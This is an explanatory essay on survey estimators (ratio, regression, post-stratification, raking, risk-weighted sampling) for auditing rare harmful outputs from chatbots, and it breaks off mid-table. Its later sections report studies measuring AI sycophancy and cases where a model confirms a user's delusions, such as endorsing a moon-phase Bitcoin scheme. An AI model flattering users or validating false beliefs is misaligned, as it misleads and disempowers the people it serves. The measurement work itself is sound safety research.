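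The foresters do not have to believe that the line is correct. Hidiroglou and colleagues point out that the basic properties of this kind of estimator, its approximate lack of bias and its variance, hold even when the model behind it is wrong, because they rest on the random selection of the sample. A poor model costs precision. They are large-sample properties, though, since the auditor has to estimate b, and with rare harm I would be wary of what counts as large. An audit of 10,000 outputs that finds ten harmful ones has only ten cases to show how harm varies with x, and both the slope and the apparent saving could change a good deal with another sample. (When x is a yes-or-no variable, the regression estimator turns into post-stratification.)

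### Ratios with an unknown denominator

Laplace wanted the population, and he used the ratio of inhabitants to births only to bring in the total number of births, which he thought he knew. Auditors also divide one sample total by another when they have no known total, because the rate they want is itself a ratio. Dr. D's example is the share of magazine pages that carry an advertisement, estimated from ten issues. The sample size is ten issues, but the denominator is the number of pages in them, which would vary from sample to sample.

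This comes up whenever an auditor samples conversations but reports harm per response. Suppose 1,000 conversations drawn at random from a million contain 8,000 responses, of which eight are harmful. From the sample alone, the auditor estimates a rate of 8 / 8,000, or 0.1% of responses. Both counts depend on which conversations are drawn, so the estimate has the small bias described above. Its variance depends on how much the number of harmful responses in each conversation differs from what a constant rate per response would give.

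If the logs show that the million conversations contain 10 million responses, an average of ten per conversation compared with eight in the sample, the estimated rate is still 0.1%. The estimated number of harmful responses is 10,000 if the auditor multiplies the rate by the logged total, but 8,000 if the auditor multiplies the eight harmful responses in the sample by a thousand. Only the first method uses the logged total as Laplace used the births, and it is the better choice if longer conversations contain proportionately more harm. If most harm occurs in the opening exchange regardless of length, harm is not proportional to the number of responses, and the second method may be more precise.

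## A week of chatbot traffic with known topic shares

For most transcripts the auxiliary variable a developer has is a topic, and a topic has no size for harm to be proportional to. An output either concerns a sensitive topic, such as self-harm, or it does not. The week in this section is constructed, as are all the variations on it. The sensitive topic makes up 5% of the traffic, and 2% of the outputs on it are harmful. In the other 95% the harm rate is 0.1%. The overall rate is 5% × 2% + 95% × 0.1% = 0.195%. The developer audits 20,000 outputs at random, and on average the audit sample looks like this:

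| | Share of traffic | Harm rate | Audited outputs | Harmful outputs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive topic | 5% | 2% | 1,000 | 20 |
| Everything else | 95% | 0.1% | 19,000 | 19 |
| All traffic | 100% | 0.195% | 20,000 | 39 |

Before the audit, the developer knows each topic's share of traffic but none of the harm rates. The plain sample rate has a standard error of 0.0312 percentage points, or 16% of the rate. Using the sensitive topic's known share lowers the variance of the estimate by less than 1%, even though that topic has twenty times the harm rate of other traffic and contains just over half of all the harm.

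### Regression on a yes-or-no variable

Let x be 1 for an output on the sensitive topic and 0 for any other. The population mean of x is the topic's known share, W, and its sample mean is the topic's share of the audit sample, w. Write p̂₁ for the harm rate that reviewers find on the topic and p̂₂ for the rate they find elsewhere. When x takes only two values, the best-fitting line passes through the average of each group, so its slope is p̂₁ − p̂₂. The plain sample rate is wp̂₁ + (1 − w)p̂₂, and the regression estimator adds the slope times the gap between W and w:

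wp̂₁ + (1 − w)p̂₂ + (p̂₁ − p̂₂)(W − w) = Wp̂₁ + (1 − W)p̂₂.

The sample share w cancels, leaving the sum of each category's sample harm rate weighted by its known share, which is post-stratification. The same thing happens with more categories if the regression has a separate yes-or-no variable for every category but one. Lehtonen and Pahkinen (2004), in *Practical Methods for Design and Analysis of Complex Surveys*, treat post-stratification as a special case of a generalized regression estimator.

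Knowing the shares therefore reduces the variance by a fraction ρ², as for any regression estimator. In the constructed week, the correlation ρ between topic and harm is 0.094, so the variance falls by 0.88% and the standard error falls from 0.0312 to 0.0311 percentage points. The developer could get the same improvement without knowing any shares by auditing about 180 more outputs, which would take six hours at two minutes each.

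The saving is small because an unlucky mix of topics changes the estimate very little. About one random sample in twenty will contain 1,050 or more outputs on the sensitive topic instead of the expected 1,000. With exactly 1,050, reviewers find 39.95 harmful outputs on average instead of 39, and the plain rate is about 0.005 percentage points too high, less than a sixth of its standard error. Post-stratification removes that error but not the much larger one from random variation in which outputs are sampled within each topic.

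The same method helps far more when categories come closer to determining the outcome. Lehtonen and Pahkinen estimate the number of unemployed people in 32 Finnish municipalities, seven of them urban, from a random sample of eight. The sample included three towns, when a proportionate share would have been about two, and towns have many more unemployed people than rural municipalities. The plain estimate was 26,440, against a true figure of 15,098. Weighting the urban and rural averages by the known number of municipalities of each type lowered the estimate to 18,106 and halved the estimated variance.

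### The ratio estimator with harm outside the topic

The ratio estimator does slightly worse than the plain rate, which ignores topic. In the sample with 1,050 sensitive-topic outputs, it gives 39.95 / 1,050 × 5%, or 0.190%, which is as far below the true rate as the plain rate of 0.200% is above it. It overcorrects because it scales down all the harm, including the half that occurs in other traffic and doesn't depend on how many sensitive-topic outputs the auditor drew. Over all possible samples, its variance is about 0.1% higher than that of the plain rate.

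The earlier condition for the ratio estimator to win, ρ > k/2, has a simple meaning here. For a single category with harm rate p₁, and a rate p₂ elsewhere, dividing ρ by k gives

ρ / k = W(p₁ − p₂) / p.

The numerator is the topic's excess harm, meaning the harmful outputs beyond the number expected at the rate of other traffic. The ratio estimator beats the plain rate only if this excess is more than half of all harm. In an average audit, 20 harmful outputs are on the sensitive topic, and one would be expected at the background rate of 0.1%. The excess is therefore 19 of the 39 harmful outputs in the audit, or 48.7%.

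If all the harm is on the sensitive topic, p̂₂ is always zero and the post-stratified estimate reduces to Wp̂₁. This is the topic's known share times the ratio of harmful outputs to on-topic outputs in the sample, which is also the ratio estimate. The ratio and regression estimators therefore agree in every sample. With a harm rate of 2% on the topic and none elsewhere, both reduce the variance by 1.9%.

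### The most that categories can save

A simple formula gives the saving for any number of categories. Let Wₕ be the known share of category h and pₕ its harm rate. The variance of the harm label, p(1 − p), is the sum of two parts:

within categories: Σ Wₕpₕ(1 − pₕ)

between categories: Σ Wₕ(pₕ − p)² = Σ Wₕpₕ² − p².

In a large sample, post-stratification removes the variance between categories and leaves the variance within them. The saving is therefore

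(Σ Wₕpₕ² − p²) / p(1 − p).

Now divide the top and bottom by p. Since Wₕpₕ / p is the share of all harmful outputs that lie in category h, the sum becomes an average of the categories' harm rates, with each category counting in proportion to the harm it contains. Call this average q. To find it, one could pick harmful outputs at random, look up the harm rate of the category each one came from, and average the results. Then

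variance saving = (q − p) / (1 − p).

In the constructed week, 20 of every 39 harmful outputs come from a category with a harmful-output rate of 2% and the other 19 from one with a rate of 0.1%, so q, the average of these rates over harmful outputs, is 1.07%. Subtracting the overall rate of 0.195% and dividing by 0.99805 again gives a saving of 0.88%.

Knowing the topic shares cannot reduce the variance by a fraction larger than the harm rate of the worst category. This is because the weighted average of the category harm rates cannot exceed the highest one, and subtracting the overall harm rate p and then dividing by 1 − p can only lower it. If no topic has a harm rate above 2%, topic shares cannot reduce the variance by more than 2%, however many topics there are and however large the audit. To halve the variance, a developer would need a typical harmful output to come from a category where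 about half the outputs are harmful.

Narrower categories help when they isolate the harm. Suppose the sensitive topic consists of two subtopics, one with 1% of the traffic and a harm rate of 8%, the other with 4% of the traffic and a harm rate of 0.5%. The topic still has a harm rate of 2%, but using the subtopics' shares raises the saving from 0.9% to 3.2%. The next table makes one category smaller while keeping the overall rate at 0.195% and the same 20 of 39 harmful outputs inside that category.

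| Category's share of traffic | Harm rate in the category | Variance saving |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.125% | 80% | 41% |

It would take an accurate harm detector to produce a category like the last one.

Sorting by a model's predictions can reduce variance more when the outcome is common. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) describes a study in which a language model scored the quality of essays and people then graded some of them. Sorting the essays into quartiles by the model's score before choosing which to grade lowered the variance by 16 to 19%. Quality varies across the whole set of essays, so even a rough sorting captures a fair amount of the variation. When harm is rare, sorting transcripts into categories captures almost none of the variation unless a category is mostly harmful.

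More categories also have a cost, because the auditor does not control how many audited outputs fall into each one. Lehtonen and Pahkinen give an approximation that includes it. Without the finite population correction, it is

variance ≈ (1/n) × [ Σ WₕSₕ² + (1/n) × Σ (1 − Wₕ)Sₕ² ],

where Sₕ² is the variance of the harm label within category h. With 20,000 audits the extra term only reduces the saving from 0.88% to 0.83%. At about 1,100 audits it cancels the saving completely, and in a smaller audit the post-stratified estimate is less precise than the plain one.

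If the categories are unrelated to harm, the extra term raises the variance by a fraction of about (H − 1)/n, where H is the number of categories. Two hundred irrelevant topics would add 1% to the variance of the 20,000-output audit, more than the sensitive topic saves. They could also look useful, because chance differences between the topics' sample rates would, on average, make the formula for the saving show a gain of about 1%.

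With a few large categories, using them only after drawing the sample loses very little precision compared with using them to draw it. In *Adjusting Treatment Effect Estimates by Post-Stratification in Randomized Experiments*, Miratrix, Sekhon and Yu (2012) similarly concluded that post-stratifying an experiment's results is nearly as efficient as sorting the subjects into groups before assigning treatments.

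### A sample with the wrong mix

Known shares matter much more when something other than chance has distorted the sample. Valliant (1993), in *Post Stratification and Conditional Variance Estimation*, gives two reasons to post-stratify, which are to reduce variance and to correct bias from a sampling frame that covers the population poorly. Reducing bias is by far the better reason when harm is rare.

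Suppose that a faulty script draws too many outputs from the sensitive topic, so that they make up 15% of the audit sample instead of 5%. Reviewers find, on average, 60 harmful outputs among the 3,000 on the topic and 17 among the other 17,000. The raw rate is 77 / 20,000, or 0.385%, almost twice the true rate. The usual 95% interval runs from 0.30% to 0.47% and misses the truth altogether. Auditing more outputs with the same script would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Post-stratification gives

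5% × 60/3,000 + 95% × 17/17,000 = 0.195%.

An equivalent method is to weight each audited output by its category's known share of traffic divided by that category's share of the sample. An output on the sensitive topic then counts as 5/15, or a third of an output, and any other counts as 95/85, or about 1.12.

Researchers already make this correction when they evaluate language models. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrites benchmark questions in the styles of different people to see whether models' scores change. Some rewrites fail, and the failure rate varies with question difficulty, so the surviving questions may be easier than the original set. To correct for this, the paper groups the original questions by how well all the tested models do on them, computes a model's score within each group, and weights each group's score by the group's share of the original benchmark.

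Reweighting can make an estimate more or less precise, depending on which category the sample has too much of. In the audit with 15% sensitive-topic outputs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.026 percentage points, and its variance is 29% lower than that of the raw rate from a properly random sample. Auditors sometimes over-sample risky categories deliberately for this reason. If the script had instead drawn only 1% of the sample from the sensitive topic, the raw rate would be 0.119%. The reweighted estimate would still average 0.195%, but its standard error would be 0.054 points, because the estimate for the topic would come from only 200 outputs, about four of them harmful.

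A common rule for how unequal weights affect variance gets both cases wrong. *Practical Considerations in Raking Survey Data* (Battaglia, Hoaglin and Frankel, 2009) gives the design effect due to weighting as 1 + cv², where cv is the coefficient of variation of the weights. By that rule, the variance should rise by 8% when the sample contains too many sensitive-topic outputs and by 16% when it contains too few. Instead, it falls by 29% in the first case and almost triples in the second. The rule works when the weights are unrelated to the outcome, but here the outputs with unusual weights are also the ones most likely to be harmful.

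All these corrections depend on an assumption about each category. Junker's *Post-Stratification Challenges* (2012) states it for surveys, where the weights work only if, within a category, whether people respond does not depend on the answer they would have given. In Junker's fictional example, a university surveys 100 students about their weekly hours of work, and only 20 reply. Weighting the replies by sex and college changes the average from 30.05 hours to 29.91. If the busiest students in every group had been too busy to reply, both averages would be too low, and no one could tell from the 20 replies.

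Post-stratification assumes that, within each topic, an output's chance of entering the audit sample is unrelated to whether it is harmful. The faulty script satisfies this assumption if it draws at random within each topic. A log that keeps conversations longer when users report them probably does not. Suppose that, because of such a log, the audited outputs on the sensitive topic have a harm rate of 4% instead of 2%. With 15% of the sample on that topic, the raw rate would be 0.685%, and post-stratification would reduce it to 0.295%. This removes most of the error, but the estimate is still about 50% above the true rate. The reweighted sample matches the known topic shares exactly whether or not the assumption holds, so the match is not evidence that the estimate is right.

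### Raking when only some totals are known

A developer may want to correct for product as well as topic. Full post-stratification then requires the share of outputs in every combination of the two, such as sensitive-topic outputs in the consumer app. The developer may have topic shares from a usage report and product shares from billing records, but not the share of each combination.

Deville and Särndal (1990), in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling*, describe a general method for using whatever totals are available. Each sampled unit starts with a weight equal to one divided by its probability of selection. Calibration changes these weights as little as possible while making the weighted sample match every known total exactly. Different measures of the change give different estimators, including the regression estimator and raking. When the developer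 knows the count for every combination of categories, the standard measures all give post-stratification.

Raking, which dates to a 1940 paper by Deming and Frederick Stephan, adjusts the weights to match one set of totals, then the other, and repeats until both match. Suppose 15% of the outputs in the distorted audit are on the sensitive topic. Suppose also that 70% come from the consumer app and the other 30% from the API, the interface that other companies' software uses. The known shares are 5% for the sensitive topic and 60% for the app.

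| Weighted number of outputs | Sensitive, app | Sensitive, API | Other, app | Other, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 2,400 | 600 | 11,600 | 5,400 |
| After matching topics | 800 | 200 | 12,965 | 6,035 |
| After matching products | 697 | 257 | 11,303 | 7,743 |
| After repeating both steps | 731 | 269 | 11,269 | 7,731 |

Matching the product totals moves the topic shares slightly off target, with the sensitive topic falling to 4.8%, but a second round brings every total to within one output of its target. Battaglia and colleagues report that raking usually converges within three to ten rounds.

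Raking takes the relation between topic and product from the sample, and that relation may be wrong. Suppose the true numbers, on the same scale of 20,000, are 600 sensitive-topic outputs in the app and 400 through the API, with harm rates of 2.6% and 1.1%. Other traffic has a harm rate of 0.1% in both products. Raking then assigns too many of the sensitive-topic outputs to the app and produces an estimate of 0.205% instead of 0.195%. If the difference in harm rate between the two products had been the same for both topics, the errors would have cancelled. Deville and Särndal find that in practice this kind of interaction is often small enough for raking to be nearly as precise as full post-stratification. The limit on the saving still applies, because in large samples raking removes no more variance than using the full set of combinations would.

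Deville and Särndal warn that the regression version may produce negative weights. In an audit, finding another harmful output could then lower the estimated harm rate. Raking keeps every weight positive but may make some extremely large. Deville and Särndal also offer versions that keep the weights between chosen limits. Since all versions have the same variance in large samples, they suggest choosing one whose weights make sense to the user.

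Battaglia and colleagues recommend considering whether to merge any category with less than about 2% of the sample or the population, because small categories slow convergence and lead to very unequal weights. They allow that some small categories are important enough to keep. The advice to merge suits general-purpose surveys better than harm audits, where a small category with a high harm rate may be the only one worth using. Merging the 1% subtopic above with the 4% one would lose most of the saving.

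### Categories with no harmful outputs

If traffic is split into many topics, reviewers will find no harmful outputs in some of them. Suppose that the 95% of traffic that is ordinary consists of 19 topics of equal size, each with a harm rate of 0.1%. The audit contains about 1,000 outputs on each topic, so the expected number of harmful outputs per topic is one. The chance of finding none in a given topic is 37%, so about seven of the 19 topics will appear to be free of harm. The overall estimate does not suffer, because other topics will have two or three harmful outputs and make up for these, but the separate topic rates are close to useless. *Ratio and Regression Estimators* suggests about 30 sampled units per category as a reasonable minimum for its variance formula, but that textbook's examples concern common outcomes. Even at a harm rate of 2%, a sample of 30 outputs will contain a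 harmful one less than half the time.

A category with no audited outputs is worse, because it has no sample rate to weight and the post-stratified estimate is undefined. Junker advises using fewer variables to define the categories. Merging the empty category with another also works, but it requires assuming that the two have the same harm rate. That assumption may be reasonable for two similar topics, but it is much harder to defend for business customers whose transcripts are never logged.

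Statisticians also use multilevel models, which pull the rates of sparse categories toward the overall average before weighting each category by its known share. It is hard to say whether this would estimate a harm rate better than simpler methods. The blog post *Survey Statistics* (2025) reports finding no study that compares the errors of the plain mean, classical post-stratification and the multilevel approach for a whole population.

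Confidence intervals are the most serious problem. Suppose that a distorted audit of 20,000 outputs contains only 50 on the sensitive topic, so that each represents as much traffic as 20 outputs in a balanced sample. The chance that none of the 50 is harmful is 36%. If that happens, and reviewers find 20 harmful outputs on other topics, the post-stratified estimate is 0.095%, less than half the true rate. The usual formula treats the sensitive topic's rate as exactly zero and gives an interval from 0.053% to 0.137%. The 95% interval would therefore miss the true rate in more than a third of such audits.

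Health statisticians have the same problem with age-adjusted death rates, which weight each age group's death rate by the group's share of a standard population. Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022), in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*, explain that no exact interval is known for such a weighted sum. The method they call the gold standard, by Fay and Feuer, approximates the sum with a gamma distribution, which is skewed and has no negative values. For the upper limit, it adds one imaginary death to the age group where an extra death would raise the rate most, even if nobody in that group died. In the distorted audit, the imaginary event is a harmful output on the sensitive topic, which alone would add 0.1 percentage points. The resulting interval, 0.058% to 0.44%, contains the true rate but is more than four times as wide as the usual one.

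Nobody has proved that Fay and Feuer's gamma method always reaches 95% coverage, though simulations have so far supported it. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (Bayer, Fay and Graubard, 2022) compared it with two standard alternatives for rare conditions. The alternatives' 95% intervals contained the true value less than 60% of the time when only 0.5% of people had the condition, the weights were very unequal and the cases were concentrated among the highest weights. The gamma method kept its coverage in every scenario, but its intervals were often two or three times as wide where the weights varied a lot.

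The difference can be large in real data. Bayer and colleagues reanalysed a survey of undiagnosed coronavirus infections in the United States in 2020. For the 1,281 Hispanic participants, one standard method gave an interval of 2.4% to 11.8%, while the gamma method gave 2.4% to 20.0%. Their simulations suggested the narrower interval may be reasonable in that case.

Health agencies also set a minimum number of events. When Talih and colleagues wrote, the US National Center for Health Statistics withheld or flagged any rate based on fewer than 20 deaths, and they were studying whether 10 could be enough. The balanced audit's 39 harmful outputs would meet the 20-event minimum for an overall rate. The sensitive topic has an expected count of 20, so its actual count would fall below the minimum in almost half of such audits.

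## Harm rates by subject in 1.5 million Claude conversations

The constructed week used invented harm rates for each topic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) measured real ones by having AI models rate about 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, for signs that Claude might be undermining users' judgment. Even in the worst subject, fewer than one conversation in ten was rated moderate or severe, so knowing how much traffic each subject had would have added little to a small human audit.

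### What the ratings measured

Sharma and colleagues call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what a user values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could plausibly lead to one of these conditions. They rated the potential for each as none, mild, moderate or severe.

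| Type of distortion | What counted as severe | Severe | Moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms delusional beliefs or gives fabricated information | 1 in 1,300 | 0.48% |
| Value judgment | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | 0.53% |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 0.88% |

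The severe rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study, and the last column is calculated from the paper's conversation counts. In one of the rating guide's examples of severe reality distortion, a user claims to predict Bitcoin's price from the phases of the moon with 85% accuracy and wants to invest their life savings. The AI replies that this could be a genuine edge. Faulty code does not count, nor does role-play that the user knows is role-play.

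These rates differ somewhat from the harm rates defined earlier, because they count conversations and because the definitions for value judgments and actions depend heavily on what the user does. The three types can also occur in the same conversation, so adding their rates could count some conversations more than once. The share of conversations with at least one severe type could range from 1 in 1,300, if the types always overlap, to about 1 in 700, if they never do.

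Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that the potential distortions had actually occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, actual action distortion in 0.018%, and no actual value judgment distortion. They think these figures are probably too low, since users may not notice the distortion or may not return to mention it.

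### Sampling, screening and labelling

The sample consisted of 1,499,397 conversations drawn at random from consumer traffic between December 12 and 19, 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced about 62% of them and other models produced the rest, so the rates describe the service as a whole. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, first screened out conversations that were clearly technical or factual and those in which the user had malicious intent. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample, for Claude Opus 4.5 to rate. To protect privacy, the analysis ran through Clio, the Anthropic system described earlier, and nobody read the transcripts.

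The sample contained roughly 1,140 cases of severe reality distortion, so the relative standard error of that rate is only about 3%. Errors by the screener and the rater could easily be larger than this sampling error.

To test the screener, Sharma and colleagues applied the full ratings to 5,000 conversations that users had shared with Anthropic as feedback. The screener would have discarded 11.7% of those rated moderate or severe for any of the three types. If it missed the same proportion in the December sample, the true rate of such conversations would be about 13% higher than the study found. But the miss rate may well have been different, because the screener discarded 78% of the feedback conversations and 93% of the December ones.

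The check against human judgment was much smaller. One person rated 50 English-language conversations, also from user feedback, on the three types of distortion and on four related factors, such as the user's vulnerability. The researchers included extra conversations that an earlier version of the classifier had rated severe. Opus 4.5's ratings matched the person's exactly in 74% of the 350 comparisons and were within one level in 96%.

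The agreement is reasonable for a four-level scale, but it cannot validate a rate of 1 in 1,300. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated just 1% of the conversations that passed the screener as severe for reality distortion, those mistakes alone would account for almost the entire reported rate. By the rule of three, a reviewer would have to check about 300 randomly chosen conversations that passed the screener but were not severe, and find no false alarms, to show that the error rate was below 1%. Researchers could also use human labels on a random subsample to correct the rates. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as "high-precision estimates".

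### Rates and traffic shares by subject

Each subject's rate is the share of its conversations rated moderate or severe for at least one type of distortion. The figures below are approximate and come from Anthropic's description of its charts.

| Subject | Moderate or severe, any type | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | 9.5% | Under 8% |
| Society and culture | 6.2% | Under 8% |
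| Healthcare and wellness | 5.6% | Under 8% |
| Legal and government | 3% | Under 8% |
| Business and finance | 1.2% | 26% |
| Education and career | Under 1% | 38% |
| Science and technology | Under 1% | 17% |
| Creative arts | Under 1% | 14% |
| Entertainment and media | Under 1% | Under 8% |
| Other | Under 1% | Under 8% |
| Software development | Near 0% | 40% |

The paper's text gives slightly lower rates for the top three subjects, about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and about 5% for each of the other two. The five largest shares add up to 135%, so some conversations must count toward more than one subject. The shares are therefore unsuitable as weights for ordinary post-stratification, which needs each conversation to be in exactly one category. A developer could assign each conversation a main subject, or use calibration, which can handle overlapping totals.

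### What the subject shares could have saved

Sharma and colleagues do not give an overall rate to match the subject rates, but their counts show that between 0.88% and 1.88% of conversations had a moderate or severe rating for at least one type. The lower limit is the rate for action distortion alone, and the upper limit is the sum of the rates for all three types.

The exact variance reduction also depends on the missing traffic shares, but it can be at most (q − p) / (1 − p), where q is the highest subject rate and p is the overall rate. With q at 9.5%, the maximum reduction is 8.7% if p is 0.88% and 7.8% if p is 1.88%. This assumes that each conversation is counted under one subject and that no subject's rate rises above 9.5% when counted this way. Conversations that combine two sensitive subjects could have a higher rate, so a developer that knew the share of each combination might get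 a larger reduction.

The maximum is reachable only if nearly all the flagged conversations come from subjects with rates close to 9.5%. Relationships and lifestyle can't account for that many alone, because the chart shows it has less than 8% of the traffic. If its share were 8% and the overall rate were 1.3%, near the middle of the possible range, knowing that share would reduce the variance by 4.6%.

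Suppose reviewers had audited 1,000 of these conversations at random and the overall rate was 1.3%. They would have found about 13 moderate or severe cases, giving the estimated rate a relative standard error of 28%. The largest possible reduction in variance would have lowered this only to 26%, which the developer could have matched by auditing about 90 more conversations. Letting chance determine how many conversations were audited in each subject would also have added around 2% to the variance, offsetting a good part of that reduction.

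For severe cases, knowing the subject shares would have hardly helped. The 9.5% rate for relationships isn't comparable to the 0.076% rate for severe reality distortion, because it includes moderate cases and all three types. Across all subjects, about 16% of the conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion were severe. If this proportion also held in relationships, and every flagged conversation there involved reality distortion, the severe rate there would be 1.5%. If no other subject had a higher severe rate, the saving could then be at most 1.4%. An audit of 1,000 conversations would have had a 47% chance of finding no severe reality distortion, in which case the estimate would have been zero with or without weighting by subject.

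The screener's yes-or-no decision would have been a better auxiliary variable than the subject. Between 12% and 26% of the conversations that passed it had a moderate or severe rating, a higher share than in any subject. If human reviewers agreed with Opus 4.5's ratings and the screener missed nothing, knowing that 7.35% of traffic passed would reduce the variance by 11% to 24%. The misses found in the feedback data would make the reduction somewhat smaller. For severe reality distortion, the reduction would still be only about 1%.

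Subject shares are more useful when the behavior is more common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined 37,657 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives, and assigned each to its most prominent subject. An automatic classifier found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9% of them. The rate was 25% for relationships, which made up 12% of the conversations, and 38% for spirituality, which made up less than 5%, according to ThePrint. If spirituality's share was 4% and all other subjects had the same rate, knowing the shares would reduce the variance of the estimated overall rate by about 9%. The reduction would be larger if the other subjects' rates differed. An audit of 1,000 such conversations would find about 90 sycophantic ones, and knowing the shares would lower the estimate's relative standard error from 10% to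 9.6%.

### A rise over time in user feedback

Sharma and colleagues looked for trends over time in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary Claude.ai conversations. They sampled 563,612 of them from October 2024 to November 2025, taking about 43,000 from each month except the last, and applied the same screening and rating prompts. The proportion with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

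A changing mix of subjects could explain part of the rise. The six subjects with the highest rates all became more common in the feedback, while software development became less common. But disempowerment potential also became more frequent within those six subjects, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that the changing mix cannot explain the whole increase. They do not estimate how much each change contributed.

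A higher rate within a subject does not show that Claude was behaving worse. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months, and a change caused by the new models alone should have been more abrupt. Signs of vulnerability also increased, perhaps because users had become more willing to talk about their problems or because more of the people giving feedback were vulnerable. Better models may also have given users fewer basic failures to complain about, leaving conversations about personal matters as a larger share of the feedback. Any of these changes in users or feedback could raise the rate within a subject even if Claude would have given the same response to the same message.

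Thumbs up rose from 76% of ratings in October 2024 to 84% in November 2025. Users gave them more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to others, so the increase would have raised the measured rate of such conversations, but by no more than about 10% of its starting value if the rates among liked and disliked conversations had stayed the same.

Rated conversations also differ from ordinary traffic in ways that subject shares cannot correct, because users may be more likely to rate unusual conversations within each subject. Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in about 1% of rated conversations in August 2025, about twenty times the rate in the random sample from December 2025.

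One way to isolate a change in the model is to give old and new versions the same conversations. For its study of personal guidance, Anthropic collected real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. It gave newer models part of each conversation as if it were their own, then graded what they wrote next. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Both models were tested on the same kind of difficult conversation, so a change in users or subjects cannot explain the difference. But because Anthropic chose conversations in which Claude had already been sycophantic, the test does not measure how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary traffic.

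## Pinterest's use of a risk score to choose what to audit

A developer can seek out risky outputs, as Anthropic did for its guidance test, and still estimate a rate for ordinary traffic if it knows each output's chance of entering the sample. Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, does this every day to estimate how much of what people see there breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. Like post-stratification, it uses an auxiliary variable known for all the traffic, but it uses that variable to choose the sample. When harm is rare, this reduces variance far more than post-stratification does.

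### Drawing by views and risk

Pinterest's rate is the share of a day's views that went to posts breaking a given policy. Let C be the number of views a post received that day, and let Y be 1 if the post breaks the policy and 0 if it does not. The rate is ΣCY / ΣC, so a violating post with a million views counts a million times as much as one with a single view.

Pinterest's safety models give each post a risk score s. On any one draw, a post's chance of selection is proportional to

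w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε).

The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect a post's chance of being sampled. With both at 1, doubling either a post's views or its risk score roughly doubles that chance. The small constant ε gives posts with a score of zero some chance of being sampled. A post without a score can be given the day's median score, so new content can still be sampled.

To draw m posts in one pass through the day's traffic, the system gives each post a random number U between 0 and 1, divides −log(U) by the post's sampling weight w, and keeps the m posts with the smallest results. A multimodal language model then labels these posts, and the sampling weights do not correct its labeling errors.

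To undo the unequal chances, the system divides each sampled post's contribution by its draw probability p. This is the Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator, which builds on a method that the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published in 1943:

estimated rate = Σ(CY / p) / Σ(C / p),

where the sums run over the draws. With both exponents at 1 and ε negligible, the views cancel in C / p, and each draw counts in proportion to 1/s. A constructed sample of 1,000 draws shows the effect.

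| Risk score | Draws | Violating draws | Weight (1/s) | Weighted draws | Weighted violating draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 40 | 2 | 800 | 80 |
| 0.02 | 600 | 3 | 50 | 30,000 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 43 | | 30,800 | 230 |

The raw share of violating draws is 4.3%, but the estimated rate is 230 / 30,800, or 0.75%. The three violating posts with low scores account for 65% of that estimate, and a fourth would raise it to 0.91%.

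A chatbot's response usually has one reader, so in an audit of responses C would be 1, and the chance of selection would depend on the risk score alone.

### Two estimators for a segment

Pinterest also wants separate rates for segments of its traffic, such as search results or one country's viewers. It records how many of each sampled post's views came from each segment, so the same sample can be used for every segment. To estimate a segment's rate, Dobi and colleagues divide the estimated number of violating views in the segment by its total views. They use the exact total if the logs give one, and otherwise estimate it from the same sample.

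Suppose Pinterest makes 10,000 draws in proportion to views alone, each post appears in only one segment, and search has 20% of all views. About 2,000 draws should then be search posts, but the sample happens to contain 1,900, of which 19 violate the policy. Dividing by the logged total gives 19 / 2,000, or 0.95%, and dividing by the estimated total gives 19 / 1,900, or 1.00%.

With only 19 violating draws, both estimates have a relative standard error of about 23%, so the choice between them hardly matters. Using the estimated denominator cancels the random variation in how many search posts were drawn, but at a 1% rate this lowers the variance by only 0.8%. If half of the segment's views were violating, it would lower the variance by 44%. The logged denominator gives an unbiased estimate, whereas the estimated one introduces the small bias of any ratio estimator.

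A logged total must also cover the same views as the sample, which was the difficulty with Laplace's million births. If the logs count 10% more search views than the sampling frame contains, the first estimator will be about 9% too low for the views in the frame, but the second will be unaffected.

### Results in production and simulation

Over a year of daily runs, Dobi and colleagues compared this design with sampling by views alone, using the same number of labels. In three policy areas, the share of violating posts in the sample was 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as high with this design.

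Pinterest keeps its actual rates confidential, and the paper does not report how much narrower the production intervals became. The increase in violating posts gives an approximate upper limit. Auditing six times as many violating posts can reduce the variance by at most a factor of about six, and only if they all have the same weight. For the three policies, the intervals could therefore have narrowed by at most about 59% to 70%. The real gain was probably smaller because some violating posts have low scores and large weights.

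Dobi and colleagues measured interval widths in a simulation of 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violating. They repeatedly made 10,000 draws with different exponents on the risk score. The widths below are relative to drawing by views alone.

| Exponent on risk score | Effective sample size | Width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
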